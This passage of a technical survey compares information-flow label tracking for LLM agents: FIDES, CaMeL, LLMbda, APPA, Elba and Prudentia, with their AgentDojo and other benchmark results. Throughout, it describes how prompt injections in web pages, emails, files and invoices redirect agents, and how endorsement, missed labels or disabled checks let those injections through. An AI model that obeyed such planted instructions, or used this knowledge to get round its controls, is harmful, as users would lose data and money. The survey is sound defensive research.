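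Scores also have different meanings. In *GIF*, a score estimates the size of an effect. NeuroTaint gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1, based on the strength of the evidence that an influence exists. A weak but certain effect and a strong but doubtful one could receive the same number, though they call for different policies.

Estimating influence over a loop requires a rule for combining the scores of single steps. One option, analyzed here with the support agent, is to multiply the scores along each chain of steps and take the maximum where chains meet. If every step has a weight of 0.7 and the page starts at 1, `summary` gets 0.7, `notes` 0.49 and `plan` about 0.34. The fixed-point iteration still ends, because going round a loop can't increase a product of weights that are at most 1. But the result may be wrong. If each step passes on a hidden instruction intact, the page's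 control over the plan doesn't fade, yet the plan would count as trusted under a cutoff of 0.4. The fading weights in *MemLineage* carry the same risk.

With other rules, the iteration may never reach a fixed point. Suppose a field's score x is the probability that at least one of two independent influences is present, a new one with probability 0.1 and one carried over from the last turn with probability 0.5x. Then x = 0.1 + 0.45x. Starting from 0, the iteration gives 0.1, 0.145, 0.165 and so on, approaching a limit of about 0.182 without reaching it. The developer has to stop and round up, because every value before the limit is too low.

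### Missed influences over many turns

A small error rate for one call can become a large one for a run. The following calculation is derived here. Assume that a real untrusted influence occurs on every turn, that the method misses each one with a probability of 1%, and that the misses are independent. The chance of at least one miss in 50 turns is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

Suppose each turn has one influence to detect, and a method misses 1% of them independently. The chance that it misses at least one is 63% after 100 turns. To keep that chance at 1% over 50 turns, the method could miss only about one influence in 5,000.

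The convenient assumption that misses are independent is probably false. *Sightline* notes that influences at the same call site share a prompt template and tend to be missed together. Without independence, the chance of at least one miss over 50 turns could be as low as 1%, if all the misses fall in the same few runs, or as high as 50%, if no run has more than one. An attacker with a copy of the estimator can also try many versions of a page and publish one whose influence it misses, and the average miss rate then no longer describes the risk.

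A miss can also affect later turns. Suppose that on turn 12 the agent summarizes a web page, the estimator misses the page's influence, and the agent saves the summary with the label T. On turn 13 the agent reads only the summary. Even if the estimator correctly detects the summary's influence on the answer, it will give the answer the summary's label, T. Everything the agent later derives from that summary can inherit the mistake.

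In one continuing conversation, the page stays in the context with the label U, so a later estimate may still detect its direct influence. This is no longer possible once only the summary remains. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that indirect influence is also harder to detect. NeuroTaint missed none of 60 scenarios with direct copying, but missed 7 of 42 in which the text was reworded several times. If a program saves the full list of inputs with each estimated label, staff can recompute the labels if they discover a miss.

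Regenerated answers don't accumulate false labels in this way, because the model wrote them without the dismissed inputs, but they do accumulate omissions. If the program wrongly leaves out a staff note on one turn, the saved summary will lack that information on every later turn.

### When an estimated rule is not monotone

The fixed-point argument requires a monotone rule, but an estimated rule may not be monotone, because raising an input's label can lower the output's. The example below is this report's own, based on Siddiqui and colleagues' rule and their observation that extra documents can distract a model.

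The support agent answers a question using its own notes, the shop's refund policy and a web page. The policy is trusted and the page is not. The policy alone is enough to reproduce the first answer, but the notes are confusing, and the model fails if it has both the notes and the policy:

| Label of the notes | Trusted inputs | Do they reproduce the answer? | Label of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
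| T | notes and policy | no | U |
| U | policy | yes | T |

Raising the notes' label from T to U lowers the answer's label from U to T. Both labels are justified because, in the second row, the model writes the final answer from the policy alone.

Suppose the agent saves each answer as its next notes, and the same pattern holds on every turn. The label N of the notes must then satisfy N = f(N), where f(T) = U and f(U) = T. This equation has no solution, so a static analysis that starts from T would alternate between U and T forever.

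Letting labels only rise, as the procedure in *Agentic Interpretation* does, forces the analysis to stop. Here it would end at U, which covers every turn. With several fields, however, a real run may reach a lower combination of labels that the analysis never tried, and a rule that isn't monotone may give that combination a higher output label. The earlier proof that the solution covers every turn fails at this step, so a non-monotone rule needs a new proof.

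A developer can restore the old proof by replacing f with a more cautious rule that returns the join of f's results for the given input labels and all lower ones. This rule is monotone and never returns a lower label than f does. In the example, though, it always returns U, just as the default rule does, so estimating influence provides no benefit there.

A monitor does not need to solve an equation and can apply f once per turn. But the proof that a monitor never blocks a sink the static analysis has approved also relied on monotonicity, so that guarantee no longer holds.

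The methods that keep the original answer avoid this problem for a single recorded call. They use the text to fix the list of influential inputs, and the output label is then the join of those inputs' labels, which is monotone. (*Sightline* describes its classifier as not monotone, but with respect to amounts of attention rather than labels.) The list applies only to that call because different text may lead the model to use different inputs. A static analysis would need a list that holds for any text the program might receive, including text an attacker might write later.

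## Keeping untrusted data out of the agent's context

The methods in the previous section try to replace the default rule for model calls with a more precise one. Isolation keeps the default rule but changes the query so that untrusted text never enters the context the agent uses to choose its actions.

The least solution for an ordinary conversation's label was C₀ ⊔ R, where R covers every tool result that the loop might append. With isolation, the program appends only part of what the tools return, so the solution falls to C₀ ⊔ V, where V is the join of the labels on that part. When the program lets in only trusted data, the context stays trusted however many web pages the tools fetch. The pages can still pass between tools, files and other models, keeping their own labels. The difficulty is getting the agent to work with text it can't read.

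### Restoring the label after a separate task

LIO's `toLabeled` does this for ordinary programs by sealing the result of a separate piece of work and restoring the caller's label. In the version Buiras and colleagues describe, the work can use everything the caller has already read, so it starts from the caller's label. The label chosen for the result must therefore be at least as high as the caller's.

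Restoring the label is safe only if the work reveals nothing except its sealed result. However, the caller waits for the work to finish, so any public message the caller prints afterwards reveals that the work finished. If the work hangs whenever a secret bit is 1, the message reveals that the bit was 0.

A sequential program leaks slowly this way, because it hangs at the first bit that is 1. *Addressing Covert Termination And Timing Channels In Concurrent Information Flow Systems* (2012) points out that the leak is more dangerous in concurrent programs. For example, a program could start 128 threads, one for each bit of a key, and have each thread print its number after its `toLabeled` block. The missing numbers would reveal the whole key in a single run.

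This is a good reason to restrict `toLabeled` when a program has several threads. The 2012 paper's remedy is to run work whose ending may depend on a secret in a separate thread, so that the caller doesn't have to wait. In the Haskell library LIO, documented on Hackage, `lFork` starts such a thread and returns a labeled placeholder for its result. A thread must raise its own label before it waits for the result, and after that it can no longer print the public message.

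An agent that waits for a separate task has the same weakness. A web page might stall the agent by keeping the task from ever finishing, even though none of the page's text enters the agent's context.

### Two models and a store of variables

Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes it as a split between a privileged model, which can call tools, and a quarantined model, which processes all untrusted data. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answers by variable name but can't read them. An instruction hidden in the data can therefore make an answer wrong, but it never enters the privileged model's context, and the quarantined model has no tools to misuse.

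CaMeL follows this pattern. Its privileged model writes the whole program before any tool runs, and the program passes values between the tools and the quarantined model. Nothing goes back to the privileged model unless the program fails. The error message it then receives creates the retry leak described earlier.

FIDES, the agent by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time and hides only what would raise the context's label. When a tool returns a result, the planner goes through it field by field:

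```
if the field's label ⊑ the context's label
    show the field to the model
otherwise
    store the field and its label under a new name
    show the model only the name
```

Before a later tool call, the planner replaces each name with the stored value and its label. A call can therefore combine a trusted choice of tool with an untrusted argument.

FIDES also gives the model two tools for using hidden values. The first, `query_llm`, sends a question and some variables to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. The answer's label is the join of the context's label and the labels of those variables. The second, `inspect`, puts a variable's contents into the context and raises the context's label accordingly.

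Hiding only some fields leaves the planner with more information to use. In one banking task from the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent has to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were trusted, so they were visible, but an untrusted subject line was hidden. GPT-4o judged a large transaction suspicious from its amount, without reading the subject. The context therefore stayed trusted, and the policy allowed the agent to change the password.

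The visible structure of a result can also influence the agent. In another task, the user asks FIDES to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The channel names and message texts are hidden, but the planner can count the messages. It finds an empty channel and passes its hidden name to the tool that adds Alice, and its context remains trusted throughout. Anyone who can post in a channel can change its count and so influence which channel Alice joins. If outsiders can post, the list itself should have the label U. FIDES would then hide the whole list under one name, and the planner could no longer count the messages.

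### Summarizing three emails

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize the top three emails and send the summary to the user on Slack. With the basic planner, the model can write the summary, but the policy blocks the Slack message, just as it blocked the forwarded emails in the earlier example.

With hidden variables, the same task goes like this:

| Step | What the model sees afterwards | Label of the new value | Context label |
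|---|---|---|---|
| The user states the task | the request | T | T |
| `read_emails(3)` | the name `#emails` | U | T |
| `query_llm("Summarize", #emails)` | the name `#summary` | U | T |
| `send_message(user, #summary)` | that the message was sent | T | T |

In the last call, the choice of tool and the recipient are trusted because they come from the user's request, but the message text is untrusted. The policy in the earlier section on sinks joins the labels on the decision and all the arguments, so it would still block the call. Hiding untrusted data helps only if the policy checks each argument's label separately. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy for this tool could require a trusted decision and recipient but allow an untrusted message.

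If the model used `inspect` to read the emails and summarize them itself, the context would become untrusted before the call, and both policies would block it.

The variables protect the choice of action and its recipient, but not the content of the summary. One of the emails could contain an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty or false summary. That may be tolerable in a message to the user, but a policy that allowed untrusted arguments in payments would let an attacker supply the account number. The developer therefore has to decide, for each tool, which arguments may be untrusted.

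### Forked conversations, branches and subagents

FIDES and CaMeL build the separation between models into their design. Garby and colleagues instead provide two operations in LLMbda with which a program can create it:

- `fork e` runs e on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original conversation and its label. The value of e comes back with its own label.
- `clear` empties the current conversation and resets its label to the control label pc.

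A program can use `fork` alone to ask several independent questions after a shared introduction. In one example, the program explains the format of British postcodes to the model once, then extracts a postcode from each of three addresses in a separate fork, so no address can affect how the model handles the next one.

A library function called `quarantine` forks the conversation, clears the copy and then asks the model a question. Without clearing, the copy would include everything said so far, and if that contained a secret, an answer about a web page would be both secret and untrusted. Clearing can lower the label because it also removes the text, just as `plan := user` lowered the plan's label in an earlier example. As with `send`, LLMbda allows `clear` only if pc is at or below the conversation's label.

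APPA's child branches start from a copy of the conversation and also inherit its label. Kravchenko and colleagues explain that a lower starting label would let a child release private data the parent had already read. The child's own reading raises only the child's label. A branch can end in three ways:

- The program discards the branch, and the parent's conversation and label stay as they were.
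- The child returns a labeled value. If the value would raise the parent's label, the parent must accept the rise.
- The child returns a value that has passed a registered check, and the developer's declaration for that check determines its label.

One such check restricts the return value to a format that the parent fixes before the child reads anything. For a support ticket, the format might allow a number, plus a severity and a component chosen from fixed lists. It excludes free text, so the child can't pass on an instruction in words. But a hijacked child can still choose a false value from a list, so Kravchenko and colleagues leave the return value untrusted unless the developer explicitly decides otherwise.

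Discarding a branch removes its text from consideration but does not undo its actions, such as an email the child has already sent. APPA therefore records completed actions in a log that all branches share, so an agent can't evade a rule against sending something twice by having a child send the second copy.

The shared log also lets a child influence its parent without raising the parent's label. Suppose the parent may send a notice only after someone has completed a review, and a child does the review after reading an untrusted page. The page can influence whether the child completes the review, and therefore whether the parent may send the notice. APPA guarantees that every exception to the policy has an explicit authorization, but Kravchenko and colleagues do not claim general noninterference.

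In Elba, a Haskell library by Zhou and colleagues, the model answers a request with a program. The library runs the program only if it has the type the developer specified. The type limits which actions the program can take. For example, a program that should return a number can't delete files, because deleting files would give it a different type. If the type check fails, the model gets the error and tries again before any tool has run.

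Elba forms an agent loop by letting the generated program call an agent and pass it a task and data. Each subagent must obey the type that applies at the point of the call, so a parent can give it fewer powers but not more. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the type system enforces a property for every well-typed program, the property still holds when programs can call agents. For trust labels, Elba uses LIO, which checks them at run time, so a label check can still stop a well-typed program.

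Calling a subagent inside `toLabeled` gives the same separation as the dual-LLM pattern, because the outer agent gets only a sealed value. A messaging tool can accept the sealed value directly and check its label. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent can still use tools. It could read a web page, follow a link on it and summarize what it finds, so the outer agent doesn't have to plan each step without seeing the content. After the subagent has read the page, the label checks limit what else it may do.

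| Mechanism | What enters the separate context | What returns | Label on what returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `toLabeled` | anything the caller has read | a sealed value | chosen by the caller in advance |
| Dual-LLM pattern | a question and untrusted text | the name of a stored answer | no formal label, but untrusted by design |
| CaMeL | a question and values from the program | a value inside the interpreter | follows from the inputs |
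| FIDES | a question and hidden variables | the name of a stored answer | join of the labels on the context and the variables |
| LLMbda's `quarantine` | the prompt only | the answer as a value | join of pc and the labels on the prompt |
| APPA's branches | a copy of the conversation | nothing, a labeled value or a checked value | the value's own label, or the one declared for the check |
| Elba's subagent in `toLabeled` | a task and some data | a sealed value | chosen by the caller in advance |

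Adding these mechanisms to an existing agent requires control over what the model sees. According to Kravchenko and colleagues, a gateway between the agent and its tools is enough to check calls, but using branches requires access to the program that assembles the model's context.

### When the next step depends on the hidden text

In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. Suppose outsiders can add items to the list. On Monday the list has an item to book a meeting room, and on Tuesday it has one to email the accountant. If the program hides the list, the model sees only the request and the name `#todo` on both days, so it has no basis for booking a room on one day and sending an email on the other.

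Costa and colleagues call such a task data dependent because no single sequence of tool calls solves it for every state of the data. The email summary is data independent, since its later calls refer to earlier results by name and the same three calls therefore work whatever the emails contain.

The agent can make the decision somewhere else, but the label follows it:

- If the planner opens the list with `inspect`, its context becomes untrusted, and so does its next tool call.
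- A program written in advance can ask a quarantined model what kind of task each item is and branch on the answer. Inside the branch, the control label is U, so any tool call there is untrusted.
- A subagent can read the list and act on it, but its own context is then untrusted, and it can take only the actions that the policy allows in an untrusted context.

These labels are correct, because whoever writes the list decides what the agent does. The agent can finish the task only if the policy allows the necessary actions under an untrusted label, a person approves them, or the program relabels something as trusted. In FIDES, for instance, a quarantined model can answer yes or no, or choose from a fixed list such as "schedule a meeting" and "forward the email". The next section covers when a program may treat such an answer as trusted.

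Branching on hidden text without checking labels defeats the separation. Garby and colleagues found this when they ran CaMeL with its policy checks off on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had never seen the file, but it wrote a loop with a case for each tool, which could carry out the file's instructions. Whoever controlled the file could then choose the tools, and two attacks succeeded this way.

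Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent. The share is 5% for workspace tasks, 10% for travel, 43% for Slack and 44% for banking, so isolation without relabeling should work much better in some settings than in others.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

The designers of each system ran the tests described here. Costa and colleagues published theirs in 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The table shows the average share of tasks completed across AgentDojo's four settings, with no attacks:

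| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Basic, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1. With the checks off, it was 23.7 points lower with GPT-4o but only about 6 points lower with o1, because the models sometimes confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. Much of the loss from hiding data therefore came from GPT-4o, the weaker model, having difficulty with the variables.

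The benefit also depended on the type of task. With both models, FIDES with checks completed fewer travel tasks than the basic planner. The policy already allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context, so hiding data made the tasks harder and unblocked few additional tool calls.

Some of the completed tasks reflect weaknesses in the benchmark. A version of the planner that could never read hidden values completed 43% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o, but only 2% with o1. Costa and colleagues attribute these successes to incomplete scoring, tasks where doing nothing was correct, and lucky guesses, such as recommending the right hotel without seeing its rating.

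In the attack tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner without checks and 21 against FIDES without checks. Those 21 succeeded because the planner could read a hidden value and then continue. With checks, no injection succeeded against either planner. That result excludes cases that Costa and colleagues removed manually because they considered them misjudged, permitted by the policy or limited to changing text.

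The test favored the labels. A data field counted as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so every attack began in a field labeled untrusted. The policy for consequential actions also checked only the choice of tool, not its arguments. It would have allowed a payment to an account number from a malicious invoice, as long as the decision to pay was trusted. The zero result therefore shows that the checks stopped untrusted text from choosing consequential actions, but not that they stopped it from redirecting an action the user had requested.

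### LLMbda and CaMeL on banking tasks

In 2026, Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and reran CaMeL for comparison. Each task ran three times, so the maximum in the following table is 48:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, checks on | 36 | 31 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 18 | 18 |

The checks cut CaMeL's completed tasks nearly in half. The LLMbda agent did about as well with checks as CaMeL did without them, although the confidence intervals extend roughly 20 percentage points either way.

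The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of `fork` and `clear`, because the LLMbda agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets the model write relabeling steps into its program before seeing any outside data. Without permission to relabel, the agent completed 26 tasks instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5, and 30 instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus, the third model tested. It still completed more tasks than CaMeL with checks.

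The LLMbda agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs across the three models. Both failures came from the same combination of task and attack with GPT-5.2. The user asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The program had relabeled the file's contents as trusted, so the label check allowed the payment.

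In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file access that a program for the user's task would never contain. Writing the program before reading any data is normally enough to defeat those attacks. The other 47 combinations test the labels better, and both failures occurred in the 423 runs of those combinations.

### Tests on models that resist the standard attacks

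In 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared Elba with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. With checks on and no attacks, Elba completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With checks off, Elba completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. Letting subagents use tools therefore recovered some of the tasks lost to CaMeL's stricter separation, but the checks still prevented Elba from completing many tasks. Elba also took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its agents make more model calls as new data arrives.

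None of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against either system with any of the four models, even with the checks off. To test the checks themselves, Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent received text containing a planted instruction, the program removed the real task from its prompt and left only the attacker's text. The simulation covered 735 runs for each model:

| Elba | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
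|---|---|---|
| Checks off | 16% to 42% | 67% to 76% |
| Checks on | 0% | 40% to 48% |

This is stronger evidence than the standard test because the result with checks on doesn't rely on the model refusing an instruction. However, it covers only the attack goals in the benchmark and still depends on correct labels and policies. The checks also blocked a substantial share of legitimate work.

Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their 2026 evaluation of APPA because GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the planted instructions in 160 unprotected workspace runs, whereas GPT-4o followed 31%. They also note that AgentDojo tasks usually end with the action the user asked for. A clean context makes no difference after that action, so the benchmark can't measure the main benefit of a disposable branch.

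They instead used AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 longer office tasks. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Half the runs used an extra prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in data.

| Benchmark | Tasks completed with APPA | Successful attacks with APPA |
|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 64.2% to 76.7% | 0 of 720 runs |
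| Bench-Corp | 87% to 91% | 0 of 600 runs |

The attacks succeeded against unprotected agents 40.0% to 69.2% of the time on AgentThreatBench when the extra prompt was present, and 30.0% to 39.5% of the time overall on Bench-Corp. The 1,320 protected runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

Another experiment on Bench-Corp tested APPA with and without branches. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88.0% of tasks with branches and 56.5% without them. No attack succeeded in either case, so the checks alone were enough to stop the tested attacks.

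Bench-Corp was designed together with APPA to exercise APPA's features, so the size of this gain may not carry over to other work. The same caveat applies to the comparison with FIDES. It completed 36% to 46% of the tasks in two configurations that Kravchenko and colleagues set up themselves, and those configurations left out several rules that the tasks were designed to test, such as sending only to exact recipients or sending something only once.

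## Lowering a label inside a loop

Keeping untrusted text out of the context doesn't help when the agent's next action depends on that text, as it does with the to-do list that outsiders can edit. Kravchenko and colleagues prove for APPA that once a call fails because its label is too high, nothing else the agent reads can unblock it, since a join never lowers a label. Someone has to permit the call, or registered code has to replace or relabel the data. When they removed the remedies that APPA offers after a blocked call, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 35.0% of the Bench-Corp tasks, down from 88.0%.

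Endorsement means deliberately relabeling untrusted data as trusted. Its counterpart for secrets is declassification, which lowers a secrecy label so that more people may read the data. Both are exceptions to the rule that data may only move upward, so each needs its own argument for why it is safe.

### Who may decide to release a secret

Under robust declassification, a principle Zdancewic and Myers described in 2001, untrusted data must not decide what a program releases. In Microsoft's inbox example, Alex may decide to show Marco the sales figures early, but a stranger's web page must not cause the agent to send him the same figures.

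*SPIDES* (2026), which describes label tracking for agents that use a web browser, turns the principle into a rule for tools that only send data. A call may go ahead if its context and inputs are trusted, or if every recipient may already read the data:

| Context and inputs | Recipients may read the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T | yes | allowed |
| T | no | allowed, as a declassification |
| U | yes | allowed |
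| U | no | blocked |

Costa and colleagues reason that we can assume a release from a trusted context is intentional. But a model can make mistakes even without an attacker. If Alex's company treats all internal mail as trusted, this rule lets the agent accidentally send Marco the figures. The reader lists prevented that leak in Microsoft's example.

The rule also links the two halves of a label. Endorsing a text makes decisions based on it count as trusted, and a trusted decision may release secrets to anyone. If a hostile email is endorsed, its sender can therefore control both what the agent does and who receives its secrets.

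### Existence is not safety

Suppose the shop adds a check to its support agent and endorses whatever passes through it:

```
plan    := model(notes)
notes   := endorse(check(summary))
summary := model(page)
```

The transfer function for `endorse` returns T whether its input is T or U, so it is monotone and the usual iteration finds a least fixed point. The first pass raises `summary` to U, and the second changes nothing. `plan` is trusted, and the shop's policy allows refunds on every turn.

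The labels would be the same even if `check` returned every summary unchanged. The earlier proof that a solution covers the true influences requires each transfer function to return a high enough label, which `endorse` is designed not to do. The T on `plan` now means only that any text from the page went through `check` before reaching `plan`.

Costa and colleagues mention one possible check, a prompt-injection classifier that changes a document's label from U to T, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Such a classifier would probably miss the attacker's account number in the earlier invoice example. In a loop, the classifier could also wrongly pass the page on any turn. Once a bad summary passes, its false label carries over to later turns, as it does after a missed influence.

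### A rule that never settles

Some relabeling rules have no fixed point at all. Suppose a developer wants the agent to clean its note when the note is untrusted and to add new material when it is trusted:

```
if label(note) = U
    note := clean(note)            and label it T
otherwise
    note := note + model(page)     and label it U
```

| After turn | What the agent did | Label of `note` |
|---|---|---|
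| start | – | T |
| 1 | added web text | U |
| 2 | cleaned the note | T |
| 3 | added web text | U |
| 4 | cleaned the note | T |

If f is the rule for one turn, then f(T) = U and f(U) = T, so no label satisfies N = f(N). The estimated rule in the earlier example alternated this way by accident, but here a developer wrote the alternation into the program.

A monitor can still run this program, and each label is correct if the cleaning works. But the labels never settle on a final value, because the limit on how often a label can change applies only when labels never fall. If the agent uses the note to issue refunds, it can issue them only on every other turn.

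A static analysis uses a single label for the start of all turns. Both T and U occur there, so that label must be at least T ⊔ U = U, and the analysis blocks the refund on every turn. In general, a label X covers the whole run if it is at or above the starting label and f(a) ⊑ X for every label a at or below X. U passes this test, but T fails because f(T) = U.

Testing only f(X) ⊑ X is enough for a monotone rule, but not for a non-monotone one. With three levels 0, 1 and 2, suppose f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 0. Level 1 passes this test, but a run that starts at 0 rises above it to level 2 after one turn.

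The developer can avoid the problem by cleaning at a fixed place in the program instead of looking at the label:

```
note := note + model(page)
note := clean(note)
```

The note is now always U after the first line and T after the second. Both rules are constant and therefore monotone, so the analysis finds T for the start of every turn. The analysis can approve a refund after the cleaning and reject one between the two lines. The safety of the approved refund still depends entirely on `clean`.

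### Answers limited to yes or no

In FIDES, the planner can require the quarantined model's answer to have a certain type. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing output outside a given format, enforces the requirement. Costa and colleagues add the type to the label and order types by how much information they can carry:

boolean ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

One example is a request to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them asks for a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any email does, and reads the answer, which must be a boolean. If the answer is yes, a separate query extracts the date and participants into a hidden variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool unread. The context now contains an untrusted boolean. A policy may accept this for a consequential action because the type limits the untrusted influence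 to one bit. It is also hard to plant an instruction in a bare yes or no.

That bit may be all an attacker needs, as with the refund in the earlier section on graded labels. The limit also applies to each answer separately. Suppose a web page lists 20 complaints, and the agent asks one yes-or-no question about each to decide which customers get a refund. Whoever controls the page can choose among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of customers. With different questions, 20 answers could pick out a single account from a list of that length by halving the list each time. Yet when the planner reads the answers one after another, the type in the context's label is

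boolean ⊔ boolean ⊔ … ⊔ boolean = boolean

Costa and colleagues don't address this accumulation. Their one-bit argument covers a single answer, and they left constrained answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks didn't need them. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a choice from a fixed list is still a low-bandwidth channel, but they don't add up repeated uses either.

A join doesn't count repetitions, because x ⊔ x = x, so a system that limits the total number of one-bit answers a text depends on has to add them instead. If b is that number and each turn adds one more answer, the equation is b = b + 1, which has no finite solution. The rule is monotone, but iterating it gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, like the growing types in Whiley.

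Recording a set of answers instead of a number would avoid counting a copied answer twice. A monitor could give every answer its own name, but a static analysis can only name the place in the program where the query occurs, and inside a loop that place may produce any number of answers.

A cap makes the count settle. Suppose the policy tolerates 20 bits, and the label counts up to 21, which stands for "21 or more". The equation becomes b = min(b + 1, 21), with the solution 21. This has several costs:

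- A static analysis concludes that any loop with one question per turn exceeds the budget, even if the agent would stop after three turns.
- A monitor allows the first 20 answers and then blocks the action. This is label creep again, only slower.
- The height of the lattice rises from 1 to 22, so with three fields the analysis may need 67 passes instead of 4.
- If the count starts again at zero in each session, an attacker gets another 20 bits every time.

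A budget makes more sense for secrets than for trust. Leaking 20 bits of a random 128-bit key still leaves 2¹⁰⁸ possibilities, but there is no similar safety margin when a single bit determines whether a payment is made.

### Endorsement in one dimension

LLMbda's `endorse` lowers the trust half of a label and leaves the secrecy half alone. If a value has the label (trust i, secrecy s) and the program endorses it to trust level i′, Garby and colleagues give the result the label

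pc ⊔ (i′, s)

where pc is the control label. Endorsing an untrusted password to T therefore produces a trusted password that is still secret. They prove that the noninterference theorem continues to hold for secrets however the program uses `endorse` and whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses. The trust half has no such guarantee once a program endorses something.

This theorem is about labels inside the program. A tool that follows the either-or rule above would still send a secret to an outsider if an endorsement had marked the decision to send it as trusted. Confining endorsement to one dimension protects secrets only if the sending tools check secrecy separately.

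Including pc in the result stops some attacks on the trust side. If untrusted text determines which branch runs, pc is U inside that branch, and an endorsement there has no effect. The same is true when the program runs code that came from an untrusted conversation, so an attacker can't remove the U just by writing an `endorse` into that code. But if an earlier endorsement has already removed the U from the text, the code runs with full power.

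Garby and colleagues suggest blocking such chains with a wrapper called `robust_endorse`, which adds a permanent mark E to whatever it endorses and stops the run if the value already has that mark. Policies then have to accept data marked E as trusted. In the cleaning loop above, the wrapper would work on turn 1 but stop the run on turn 2, because the note still carries the mark from turn 1. The shop could instead endorse only the new web text, which has no mark yet, before adding it to the note.

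A second wrapper, `bounded_endorse`, accepts only values from a fixed list. With n entries, one endorsement lets the attacker choose at most log₂ n bits. The wrapper relabels a value, then looks it up in the list and passes on the trusted copy only if it finds a match. Looking the value up first would be more natural, but it would fail because testing an untrusted value raises pc, which makes the endorsement inside the branch useless. Garby and colleagues leave a formal bound to future work and treat any total budget as a policy matter.

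Neither wrapper solves their banking tasks. An account number doesn't come from a short list, and one endorsement is enough to let the wrong number through, as in the two successful attacks described earlier. Garby and colleagues argue that the user's own request to pay the bill in a particular file justifies the endorsement.

### Permitting a call or endorsing a text

An authority can also grant an exception to the policy, called a ruling in APPA, without changing the label. The authority, which may be fixed code, a person or another model, looks at the exact call, including its recipient and contents. A mandate set in advance limits what it may approve. The ruling applies only to that call, and Kravchenko and colleagues prove that it changes no label, so an identical call a minute later needs a new ruling.

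This leaves the label computation unchanged, and every earlier result about fixed points and monitors still holds. But a ruling can have indirect consequences. If the approved call completes a review, a later call that requires a completed review may go ahead without its own ruling.

APPA's casts only fill in unknown labels and never lower established ones. The cap on each cast limits how far wrong the new label can be, but a label that is too low can still let through a call that a correct declaration would have blocked.

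A loop can require many rulings, since an agent with ten actions to perform needs ten of them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* introduces Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that offers an alternative. Before its planner reads a hidden variable, it can ask the user to endorse the contents. If the user agrees, the text enters the context as trusted. Otherwise the planner can read the text without endorsement, which makes the context untrusted, and ask for approval of each later call that fails the policy.

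Suppose a harmless but untrusted email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. Asking the user to endorse the email takes one question, instead of ten to approve each action separately. If the user only wants an on-screen summary of the list, no later call needs approval, so asking for an endorsement would be an unnecessary interruption. Prudentia's planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can estimate which choice will lead to fewer questions.

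Approving a call is easier than endorsing a text, because the user judges one concrete action, such as a payment to a named account, rather than everything the agent might later do because of the text. If one of the ten items is malicious, the user has to notice it while reading the list, whereas with separate approvals they would see the resulting action by itself.

Prudentia offers no declassification, because whether private information may be released depends too much on the situation. But it applies the either-or rule to sending tools. Once the user has endorsed an email, the context stays trusted, and the agent may send data to people who aren't on that data's reader list. An endorsement can thus permit a declassification that the user was never asked about.

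| Mechanism | What it does to labels | How long the exception lasts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPA's ruling | nothing | one exact call | the authority's mandate |
| APPA's cast | fills in an unknown label | the rest of the run | the lowest label the cast may return |
| LLMbda's `endorse` | lowers the trust half for one value | as long as the program uses the value | pc and the secrecy half |
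| Prudentia's endorsement | marks a text as trusted in the context | the rest of the run | a person's judgment |
| FIDES's typed answers | adds a type that a policy may accept | as long as the policy accepts it | the size of each answer, but not their number |

### How many questions people get

The tests of Prudentia counted requests to a person across AgentDojo's 97 tasks, including only tasks that the agent completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

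| Agent | Requests to a person | Tasks completed without any request |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent that asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

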